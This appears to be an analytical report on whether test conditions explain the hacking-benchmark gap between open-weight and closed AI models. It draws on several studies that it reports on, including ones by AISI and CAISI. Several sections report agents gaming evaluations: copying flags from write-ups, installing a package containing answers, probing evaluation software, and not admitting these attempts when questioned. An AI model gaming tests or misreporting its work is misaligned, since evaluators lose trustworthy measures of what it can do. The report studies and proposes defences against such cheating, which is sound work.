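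The models ranked in the same order on the old and live challenges, but GPT-4.1's lead over Claude shrank from about 5.5 points to 2. The lead could have shrunk even if GPT-4.1 hadn't seen more of the solutions, because scores this close to zero leave little room for a gap in points. GPT-4.1's odds of success were about 1.6 times Claude's on the old challenges and 1.4 times on the live ones, a small difference given how few challenges either model solved. Because all three models were closed, the experiment can't show whether old challenges inflate the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed ones.

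Lee and colleagues also looked for recall more directly by adding an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompt that told the model to rely on its own reasoning and not on prior knowledge of the challenge. They tried this only with GPT-4.1 and Gemini because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available. On NYU CTF Bench, the two models' combined solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, or from 13.6% to 9.7%.

The drop that they take as a sign of contamination is weak evidence of it. A model can't reliably ignore what it has learned, and telling it not to use prior knowledge might also discourage it from applying ordinary security knowledge. GPT-4.1 lost nine solves and Gemini lost five, so GPT-4.1 went from three challenges ahead to one behind. Recall may have given GPT-4.1 its original lead, but a shift of four challenges could easily be chance.

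Web search had a larger effect. Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a search tool and had it begin each challenge with a search, as human players often do. Its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In the logs, they found 71 cases of what they call cheating. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of these and used a write-up in the other 8. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags.

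With three models and 180 challenges, the two scores correspond to 68 and 130 solves out of 540. The 71 cases could account for the whole increase of 62 if most of them produced separate solves. The agent also used search legitimately on one challenge, where it read a general guide to common techniques and then analysed the target program itself, but D-CIPHER also solved that challenge without search.

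### Tracing 1,056 flags

The full record of a run often reveals how the agent got its flag. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues present CTF-ABACUS, a system that works this out in four steps:

1. It puts the agent's commands and their results in order.
2. It finds where the flag first appears, which can be in output from the test environment, in an outside source or only in the model's own reasoning.
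3. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, separately look for an earlier step in which the agent really exploited the target.
4. Human experts review the flags that first appeared in the reasoning, to decide whether the model worked them out, remembered them or guessed.

Milner and colleagues applied this to 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, CTFTiny and a Hack The Box collection. Every model ran in D-CIPHER with a limit of $3 per attempt. Only GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are open-weight, although the paper describes the group as a mix of frontier and open-source models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max are closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* explains that Alibaba has not released the weights for Qwen 3.7 Max.

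The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The table shows where they came from, with some of the counts worked out from the paper's percentages.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out in its reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it exposed in the environment | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
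| Leaked elsewhere in the run, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Exposure was almost nine times as common as recall and lookup combined. The prompts probably explain at least part of the difference from the 71 cases in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Their agent started every challenge with a web search, whereas Milner and colleagues left D-CIPHER at its default settings.

Two of the 17 cases show how these shortcuts arise. On an InterCode-CTF challenge, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was meant to examine, so it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. On a Cybench challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website, so it went to the competition organisers' public files and found a write-up that contained the flag. Technical faults had made the intended attack impossible in both runs. A broken challenge can therefore reward memory or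 search, because a model that reported the fault and stopped would have scored zero.

### Similar inflation, different rankings

Milner and colleagues then rescored the models, counting only flags that followed an executed attack. Each model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 points, so the gap between any two models changed by at most 5.2 points. (The paper gives the drops as percentages, but they must be percentage points, because the models together lost 27.1% of their flags.)

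The choice of model explained about 0.2% of the run-to-run variation in these corrections, less than expected from chance, while the choice of benchmark explained 3.7%. The average correction ranged from 11.4 points on CTFTiny to 29.8 on InterCode-CTF.

This suggests that shortcuts inflated the models' scores by similar amounts, presumably because most of the shortcuts were exposed flags. Any model taking the test can find an exposed flag, whereas recall depends on each developer's training data. However, the models didn't all benefit from the same challenges, and only five challenges exposed their flags to all six models. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, about a third had mixed results, with some models earning the flag and others taking a shortcut, even after Milner and colleagues gave credit for flags worked out in reasoning.

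The rankings still changed, because two models with similar scores can swap places when the correction lowers one score slightly more than the other. For example, if a model at 78% loses 22 points and a model at 75% loses 18, they end up at 56% and 57%. Milner and colleagues measured these changes with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if the old and new orders are unrelated. Across all the benchmarks together, it was 0.60.

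On the Hack The Box collection, the correlation was −0.06. The typical model there recovered 87% of the flags, so the scores were probably too close together for the original order to mean much. On Cybench, where the typical model recovered only 36%, the correlation was 0.88, but Cybench also had the largest share of flags not supported by an attack or confirmed reasoning, at 31.0%. So a test can give a fairly stable ranking while considerably overstating what each model can do.

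The stricter score also overcorrects. It removes the 115 flags that human reviewers agreed the models had genuinely worked out by solving puzzles such as codes. Restoring them would cut the average correction from about 20 points to about 12. Some of the exposed flags may also be genuine solves, because finding a flag in a file can be the whole exercise on an easy challenge. When security researchers checked a sample without seeing the system's verdicts, they agreed with it on 93.5% of the solves it had judged genuine but only 86.7% of the cases where it had found no real attack.

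These results are the best available evidence on whether inflation differs between models, but they include only two open-weight models and one scaffold. The 5.2-point limit applies to the average over these four benchmarks. The difference could be larger on a single benchmark, and it could easily be larger on a test where agents are encouraged to search the web.

### GPT-5 and o3 searched for answers

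In November 2025, CAISI published a review of old logs from its own evaluations. The agents had tools for running Linux commands and Python code, both with internet access. On Cybench, GPT-5 successfully used an online solution three times and o3 did so once. CAISI found no cases where the open-weight models it lists, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528 and Alibaba's QwQ, did so successfully.

CAISI also found no cases of lookup for the closed models Claude Opus 4, three versions of Claude Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4o. It describes o3 and GPT-5 as more recent and more capable agents, which fits the idea that models that are good with tools benefit more from lookup. DeepSeek R1 solved only 16.7% of Cybench in CAISI's tests, so it may have been too weak an agent to search effectively. Current open-weight models are much better agents and might behave more like GPT-5.

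CAISI tested the models on all 40 Cybench challenges but doesn't give the total number of runs, which varied by model. In their introduction to the review, Hamin and Edelman estimate that cheating produced the solution in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs. If that figure covers just the four lookups, there were roughly 1,300 logs, or about three runs of each challenge for each of the 11 named models. That is about 120 runs per model, and a model that looked up the answer in 1% of its runs would have about a 30% chance of never doing so in that many. Finding no cases for any one open-weight model is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't look up answers.

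The lookups were also too rare to explain the gap. GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40.0%. Three lookups in about 120 runs would have added at most 2.5 points to GPT-5's score. Even if CAISI had run each challenge only once, the lookups would have accounted for at most 7.5 points of the 33.5-point gap.

A related and more common problem was that agents succeeded without using the vulnerability being tested. On CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a specified vulnerability in a server, this happened in 4.8% of the logs. In some of these, the agent overloaded the server until it stopped responding. All the models that CAISI names as having done this are closed. Overloading a server is a real attack, but it doesn't show the skill the test is meant to measure.

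Newer closed models attempt shortcuts often. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed tried one in some hacking tests. Some searched for solutions online, while others attacked systems outside the test or probed the evaluation software for answers. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4.

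These are rates of attempts, and AISI doesn't know of any that made it into its published scores. The analysis covered five closed models and no open-weight ones, so it can't show which kind tries shortcuts more often. Evaluators also can't assume that weaker models try them less often, because AISI found no clear relationship between capability and the rate of attempts. However, CAISI's *Background* cites another experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more on tasks that had no honest solution.

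### Blocking solution sites

The obvious way to stop a model from looking up solutions is to restrict its web access. When OpenAI trained and tested GPT-OSS with a browser, Wallace and colleagues had o3 search several times for every site that held a write-up or source code for one of the challenges, and they blocked every site it found. They also blocked any page that contained the correct flag, or the challenge's name if that name wasn't a common security term.

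The researchers saw no cheating through the browser. But a blocklist works only if it is complete, and the model can still reproduce a solution from its training data. Blocking sites can also remove legitimate help. Browsing rarely helped GPT-OSS with the blocks in place, but it may have been more useful without them.

CAISI now takes the opposite approach in its hacking tests and blocks everything except software installation and a short list of approved sites. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, agents had mostly used the internet to install software, but they had also consulted documentation and, for cryptography challenges, a database of factored numbers. An approved list is safer than a blocklist because any site the evaluator overlooks stays blocked. But installing software can also leak answers, as it did when the agent in Lee and colleagues'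 experiment installed the NYU package, so evaluators have to check the packages as well as the sites.

CAISI also found that its old instructions didn't forbid agents from looking up Cybench flags or walkthroughs. If one model looks up answers when no rule forbids it and another doesn't, the gap between their scores partly reflects that difference in behavior. CAISI has since added explicit rules, which make the comparison fairer as long as it also checks that the models follow them.

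AISI allowed access to the open internet in one set of tests because a capable human attacker would have it. This makes sense for a new target that nobody has written about. It is less realistic for an old CTF challenge with a solution online, because someone attacking a company's network wouldn't have a published solution to follow.

Another option is to allow web access but keep the answers off the web. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can judge if a known vulnerability is exploitable in a particular piece of software. It lets them search online, where they can find useful background information but no published answers to copy. The benchmark's security experts wrote the answers themselves and kept them private. They also removed the software's version history, which might have revealed later fixes, and ran the agents in containers without access to the answers.

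### Live contests and private tasks

Using new challenges protects against models recalling solutions from training data or looking them up on the web. However, each live contest happens only once, and Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error. Once players publish their solutions, the challenges are no longer safe for testing later models.

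This makes it particularly hard to estimate a gap in months. The evaluator has to enter the open-weight model and older closed models in the same contest to find out which one it matches. By then, the developer may have withdrawn an older model, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet during Lee and colleagues' study. Using its score from an earlier contest doesn't solve the problem, because the two contests may differ in difficulty.

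The contests may also change. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) says that recent agents solve enough challenges to place in the upper half of a live leaderboard, and discusses how organisers could redesign their events in response. If organisers make challenges harder for AI agents, a lower score the next year might reflect the new design rather than a weaker model. Human rankings will also become less useful for comparison if more human teams use the same models.

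Private tasks are easier to reuse. AISI ran agents based on nine models on 71 private CTF challenges and collected 6,390 records, which works out to ten attempts per model on each challenge. An evaluator can give the same set to a closed model now and an open-weight model six months later, as long as nobody leaks it in the meantime.

Open-weight models sometimes look weaker on private tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on several of CAISI's tests, including held-out ones, than on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, but significantly worse on a private software engineering test. Both hacking benchmarks it ran on GLM-5.2 were public. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could a real difference between the model's hacking and software skills. A private hacking test of the same two models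 would help settle the question.

Private tasks can also leak unequally. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep the tasks private, but to test a closed model, it usually has to send the tasks to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them, but the evaluator can't easily verify compliance. If private tasks did leak over repeated tests, closed models would be more likely to benefit at first. This bias would run opposite to the one that public tests may introduce into estimates of the gap in months.

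Secrecy also makes the results harder for others to check. CAISI suggests publishing the transcripts for a representative part of a test and holding back the rest. Outsiders could then look for shortcuts in the public part, although those tasks would no longer be safe to reuse.

### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators can also let shortcuts happen and look for them afterwards. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each transcript. Each model gets the score, the intended solution and a list of known shortcuts with examples, then rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked the successful ones. Giving the models the intended solution made them much more reliable, because CTF designers hide flags in so many ways that a normal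 solution can look suspicious.

Milner and colleagues tried a simpler method, a program that looked for suspicious keywords in the command that first produced the flag. It flagged 28.2% of the solves backed by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless for telling them apart. The same command can be part of an honest analysis or reveal a flag carelessly left in a file, depending on what came before it.

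Asking the model isn't reliable either. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models didn't consistently admit to them, and they described the behavior as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut.

Unequal access to models' reasoning can also distort comparisons between open-weight and closed models. A recalled flag may appear only in the reasoning before the model submits it. Anyone running an open-weight model can read all the reasoning it writes, but some developers of closed models withhold it, and AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. An audit may therefore catch more recall in open-weight models and subtract more from their scores, even if closed models recall just as many flags, which would make the gap look wider than it is.

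Two careful evaluators might also reach different results from the same transcripts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that the field still lacks a standardised approach. They include researchers from AISI, CAISI and METR, so the problem isn't limited to newcomers.

The evaluator must then decide how to treat runs in which an audit found that the model looked up the solution. CAISI suggests discarding them if they are rare and automatically scoring them as failures if they are common. Suppose that in 100 runs a model solves 60 challenges honestly, looks up the solution to 10 and fails 30. Scoring the lookups as failures gives 60%, and discarding them gives 60 out of 90, or 67%. If the model it is compared with made no lookups, that choice alone changes the gap by 7 points. Neither method shows whether the model could have solved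 those 10 challenges honestly, so where possible the evaluator should block access to the solutions and run those challenges again.

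## What the 2026 evaluations held equal

Most public estimates of the gap come from AISI and CAISI. The table lists the conditions of their four main evaluations of 2026, and of Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which separately tested one of the same models. "Not stated" means that the published report doesn't mention the condition, though the evaluators may have controlled it.

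| Evaluation | Scaffold | Tools | Attempts | Budget | Tuning per model | Safeguards | Hosting | Task privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May: DeepSeek V4 Pro | Inspect's ReAct agent | Not stated | Not stated | 1M weighted tokens | DeepSeek's recommended settings | Not stated | CAISI's own cloud servers (closed models: not stated) | Public hacking tasks |
| AISI, July: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not stated | Not stated | 5 per task, 10 on the range | 2.5M tokens per task attempt, 100M per range run | None specific to open-weight models | Refusals retried (closed models: not stated) | Not the developers' own services (closed models: not stated) | Not stated |
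| CAISI, July: GLM-5.2 | Inspect's ReAct agent, adapted for ExploitBench | Not stated | Not stated | 1M weighted tokens per CTF, 300 messages per ExploitBench bug | Z.ai's recommended settings | System safeguards off for closed models, built-in refusals left on for all | CAISI's own cloud servers (closed models: cloud services) | Public hacking tasks |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July: Kimi K3 | Not stated | Not stated | 10 on the range (ExploitBench: not stated) | 100M tokens per range run (ExploitBench: not stated) | Not stated | System safeguards off for closed models | Host not stated, but the setup limited the tests | ExploitBench public, range private |
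| Irregular: Kimi K3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Self-hosted | Not stated |

None of the evaluators lists the tools available to the models, although switching to a better-equipped machine raised scores by 9.5 points in Merves and colleagues' experiments. Only CAISI names its scaffold, a simple loop that comes with Inspect, the testing software AISI maintains.

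### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of the 70 short tasks in AISI's July comparison, while 8 require more than ten years in the field. AISI left out the other 26 tasks in its suite so it could compare the results with those of older models.

GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In 2025, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

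Both models did worse on the 32-step range. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier for hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on the range, and the headline figure of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 rather than both models.

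AISI treats the range as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also can't tell from the range why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stopped. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long job. A scaffold with better memory would help in the second case but probably not in the first.

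AISI's admission that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly matters only if the error was large enough to change which closed models they matched. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives a way to judge this. It quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. On that trend,

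ratio of task lengths = 2^(months behind / 4.7),

so a lag of four months means that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and a lag of seven months means 2.8 times. To explain even the shorter lag, AISI's setup would have had to cut GLM-5.2's task length almost in half without affecting the closed models. That would be more than a slight underestimate.

When AISI checked its results at 50 million tokens, the matched models stayed the same, so the token limit is unlikely to have caused such an error. The check doesn't rule out a scaffold or host that worked poorly with the open-weight models, because AISI doesn't report changing either.

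The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. A four-month lag in June could easily have grown to eight months by December if no open-weight model had reached the April level.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

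Hacking accounts for only a fifth of CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the only hacking test in the published results, which tied it with OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini and put it 14 points behind Opus 4.6.

Estimates of this model's lag vary widely. By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek's own results show it matching closed models about two months older. It was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and more than seven months behind on AISI's cyber range. The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different skills, and CAISI's critics blame some of the difference on CAISI's choices.

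Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a news item that collects reactions from online forums, reports the objection that private tests are biased against open-weight models because their developers can't prepare for them. This isn't very convincing, because the developers of closed models aren't supposed to prepare for them either. CAISI also says it committed to its set of tests in advance, which protects against picking the ones that make DeepSeek look bad. That commitment doesn't guarantee that the tests or the scaffold suit both kinds of model equally well.

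The more serious objection is that CAISI's simple agent and its budget of 1 million weighted tokens undersell the model. The budget is more generous than it sounds. CAISI counts

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input,

so text that the agent rereads costs very little. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its record each turn, 300 of them written by the model, and rereads the whole record every time. It could work for about 290 turns on CAISI's budget. If AISI counts every token read or written, as it did in its larger-budget study, the same agent would reach the 2.5-million limit after about 70 turns. CAISI's "1 million" would therefore allow roughly four times as much work as AISI's "2.5 million".

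The scaffold is harder to defend. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. It doesn't show that the difference is the same for every model.

CAISI's other results help separate this explanation from its main rival, which is that DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known public tests.

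| Test | Public? | Uses the agent? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | No | 91% | 90% | 1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | Yes | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | Yes | 60% | 44% | 16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly | No | 63% | 46% | 17 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | Yes | 46% | 32% | 14 |

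A poor scaffold can't explain the 17-point deficit on ARC-AGI-2, for which CAISI lists no agent budget. It also doesn't easily explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed close to Opus on SWE-Bench Verified but fell well behind on PortBench, since both tests used the same agent. Tuning to public tests fits these results better. So does the milder possibility that DeepSeek did no special tuning but reported the tests where its model happened to do well.

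Neither explanation is conclusive for the hacking result. DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond even though it isn't one of the two tests CAISI describes as held out, and its challenges come from a training platform run by Arizona State University. The model may be weaker at hacking than at software repair, or the plain scaffold may have hurt it more on hacking tasks. Running the same challenges in a second scaffold would show how much of the 14 points came from the first one.

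Hosting is a less likely cause. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, which included preserving the model's reasoning, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond. That check would miss a fault in tool calling, because GPQA-Diamond is a question-answering test that doesn't involve tools. But a model that couldn't call tools properly would be very unlikely to score 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, as this one did.

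Some independent testers were more impressed by the Chinese models than CAISI was. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites GLM-5.1's hacking ability to dispute a White House memorandum's claim that models trained on the outputs of American ones merely appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Dual Use's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, from the same site, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 on ten penetration-testing scenarios each. The two models took different approaches, and their combined results matched Opus 4.7's. The pair had twice the tokens of either model alone, and anyone with access to Opus can pair it with another model too. Still, official tests of one model at a time don't measure what open-weight models can do together.

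### CAISI's results for GLM-5.2

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, and AISI found the same on its short tasks. The two institutes used different tasks and budgets, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. The results may still share some errors, because AISI doesn't name its scaffold and could have used the same simple Inspect agent as CAISI.

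The lag makes GLM-5.2 look closer to the best closed models than it was, because those models had improved so much since February. The table gives the share of challenges solved on CTF-Archive-Diamond and the share of available marks on ExploitBench.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

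CAISI doesn't state how many attempts each model got at the CTF challenges, but its error margins suggest just one. The standard error for a single attempt at each of n challenges is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share solved. For GLM-5.2, that gives √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285), or 2.9 points, exactly the margin CAISI reports. The formula gives the reported margins for the three closed models as well.

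With margins that wide, GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 only approximately. Opus 4.6 scored 46% on the same challenges in the spring, about 7 points more than GLM-5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. CAISI judged the two similar using a combined hacking scale, which also includes older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench.

GLM-5.2 may have been sensitive to how its prompts were worded. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI doesn't describe a similar search for a good hacking prompt. The mathematics prompt mostly told the model how to format its answer, so its benefit may not carry over to an agent that works by running commands.

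Refusals probably didn't lower GLM-5.2's scores. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused in up to 300 messages on ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no malicious framing. The closed models still had their built-in refusals. If they declined some tasks, the true gap is a little wider than the measured one.

Other evaluators can't always get the safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Counting Claude's refusals as failures would have put GLM-5.2 far ahead, which may be useful to know about access but is weak evidence of ability.

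### Kimi K3 and the token cap

The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 found the widest gap of the five. Its report doesn't name the closed models in the comparison. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives their average on ExploitBench as 76.2%, 44 points above Kimi K3's 32% and 52 points above GLM-5.2's 24%.

The gap depends heavily on which closed models are included in that average. Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% on the same benchmark in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so at least one of the unnamed models must have done much better, unless the setup had changed. Compared with the named models in that earlier report, Kimi K3 was about 25 points behind Mythos Preview, 8 behind GPT-5.5 and 6 behind Opus 4.8. Its score can therefore fairly be described as either "significantly below the frontier" or "close to GPT-5.5". Without the unnamed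 models' names or release dates, the 44-point gap also can't be converted into a lag in months.

The gap is clearer at the top of the scale. Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41 for arbitrary code execution, while the unnamed models averaged 20. Bad luck couldn't explain that difference, and a better scaffold could explain it only if its effect were enormous. In Lee and Brumley's experiments, OpenAI's own software added only one bug to GPT-5.5's total.

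On the 32-step range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best closed models step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialised knowledge, so the number of steps isn't proportional to the work done. Kimi K3 finished the range in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. In earlier tests, the most reliable closed models had finished it six and seven times out of ten.

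Users' complaint about the 100-million-token cap is plausible, because Kimi K3 seems to use a lot of tokens. Zvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that its published benchmark scores come from runs at maximum effort, which typically use far more tokens than Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Sol do on similar tests. The cap is also tighter than it sounds if it includes text the agent rereads. By CAISI's weighting, 100 million tokens of mostly reread text would count as only 2 or 3 million.

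The successful run gives the objection some support because it shows that Kimi K3 could complete every step. In the other nine runs, the model may have run out of tokens, lost track of the work or made a mistake it couldn't recover from. The joint report doesn't give the number of runs that ended at the token cap, which would be the most useful figure here.

Even so, the cap is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If each doubling of the budget gained Kimi K3 three more steps (an invented rate), it would need almost four doublings, or a budget of about 1.4 billion tokens, to make up the 11.5 steps, even if the closed models gained nothing from a bigger budget. The token cap on the range also doesn't affect ExploitBench, which CAISI had limited to 300 messages in its GLM-5.2 evaluation. If the same limit applied to Kimi K3, long replies wouldn't have counted against it.

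UK AISI and CAISI published their results a few days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, and could run only some of their tests because of hosting. They therefore estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, but used several benchmarks for the other models.

A single benchmark can easily rank models in the wrong order. In CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, GPT-OSS led on Cybench by 49.5% to 40.0%, but Kimi K2 Thinking led on CVE-Bench by 50.5% to 42.2%. With a similar split, a single benchmark could have made Kimi K3 look stronger or weaker overall than it was.

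Irregular's evaluation avoids the hosting restriction because Irregular ran Kimi K3 itself. On the Atomic Tasks, which each test a specific skill, Kimi K3 solved several challenges, including some on browser exploitation and some on compromising several machines. It was also the first open-weight model Irregular had tested with a verified solve on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. On FrontierCyber, which requires new research on real targets, it made progress but had no verified solves.

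Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports on the same three sets. GLM-5.2 solved three Atomic Tasks but, according to the later Kimi K3 report, nothing on CyScenarioBench. So Irregular and the two institutes agree on the order of the open-weight models. Contamination is unlikely to explain the results on at least the Atomic Tasks, which Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes as private and designed to avoid overlap with public challenges.

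Irregular's results also give a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and the first closed models solved some of it in early 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, did the same perhaps four to six months later. But one solve is a low bar, and Irregular publishes no success rates, budgets or number of attempts. Irregular still sees a clear advantage for the best closed models, which it attributes less to security knowledge than to reliability and efficiency on long jobs, where a better scaffold or a larger budget might help an open-weight model most.

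The weakness may also be real and come from training. The Decoder connects Kimi K3's hacking results with allegations that Moonshot AI trained its models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. If those outputs included little hacking, Kimi K3 could have picked up general skills without matching security skills, and changing the test would not remove that part of the gap.

### New results from the autumn

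The next models narrowed the gap somewhat. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench.

Z.ai produced these results itself and had good reason to publish the comparison in which its model came first. GLM-5.3's practice tasks may also have resembled CyberGym more than ExploitBench. If Z.ai used the public versions of the closed models, refusals could have lowered those models' scores. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's much less favourable estimate, a lag of 6 to 7 months. As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the scores the developer selected give quite a different impression from an outside assessment.

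In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared open-weight and closed models more directly. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new ranges with stronger security measures than the old ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which AISI takes to represent the closed frontier of June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest range.

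The lag is four months counting from the model's release and five counting from the release of its weights. The second date matters more to defenders, since attackers can't remove safeguards from a model that only Moonshot AI can run. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" at 4 to 7 months. But on ranges alone, the July lag was almost seven months, so open-weight models may have caught up somewhat on long attacks. This is tentative because the ranges have changed and the new result covers only one pair of models.

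Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company reduced the hacking data before releasing the weights, which may also have lowered the model's score. Someone with the weights could try to train the hacking skills back in. If that worked, the lag for a determined attacker would be shorter than the one AISI measured.

### Could the test conditions explain the gap?

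The table gives the probable effect of each condition on the gaps that AISI, CAISI and Irregular reported. Where a report doesn't include this information, the entry is a judgement based on how the same condition affected other tests.

| Condition | Probable effect on the measured gap | Could it explain the whole gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Widened it somewhat | Very unlikely |
| Tools | Direction unknown | Unlikely |
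| Attempts | Little effect on the lag in months | No |
| Token and message limits | Widened it for Kimi K3 on the range, little effect on AISI's short tasks | Unlikely |
| Settings and prompts | Widened it slightly | No |
| No fine-tuning before the test | Widened it for a skilled attacker | Possibly |
| Safeguards | Narrowed it wherever closed models refused | No |
| Hosting | Widened it slightly, if at all | No |
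| Public tasks | Probably narrowed it | No |

The April jump in closed models makes it hard to attribute the lag to unequal testing. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 26 points below Mythos Preview and 31 below GPT-5.5, both of which were already two months old when Z.ai released it. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiment, scores with the best and worst of five scaffolds differed by about 24 points. Correcting an error that large would still leave GLM-5.2 at least two months behind. The gap would shrink by the full 24 points only if the closed models' scores stayed the same, but GPT-5.5 also gains from a better scaffold.

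A smaller error could still have changed the estimate by a month or so. A somewhat better setup might have let GLM-5.2 match GPT-5.4, which came out in March, between Opus 4.6 and the April models. The uncertainty is greater on the ranges, because a model can fail there by losing track of its work and neither AISI report from July names the scaffold.

The agreement between AISI and CAISI largely rules out faulty hosting as an explanation for GLM-5.2's results. They ran the model on different setups, and both found it comparable to the same closed model on short tasks. Accuracy varies widely among independent hosts of GLM-5.2, so two faulty installations would probably have produced different results.

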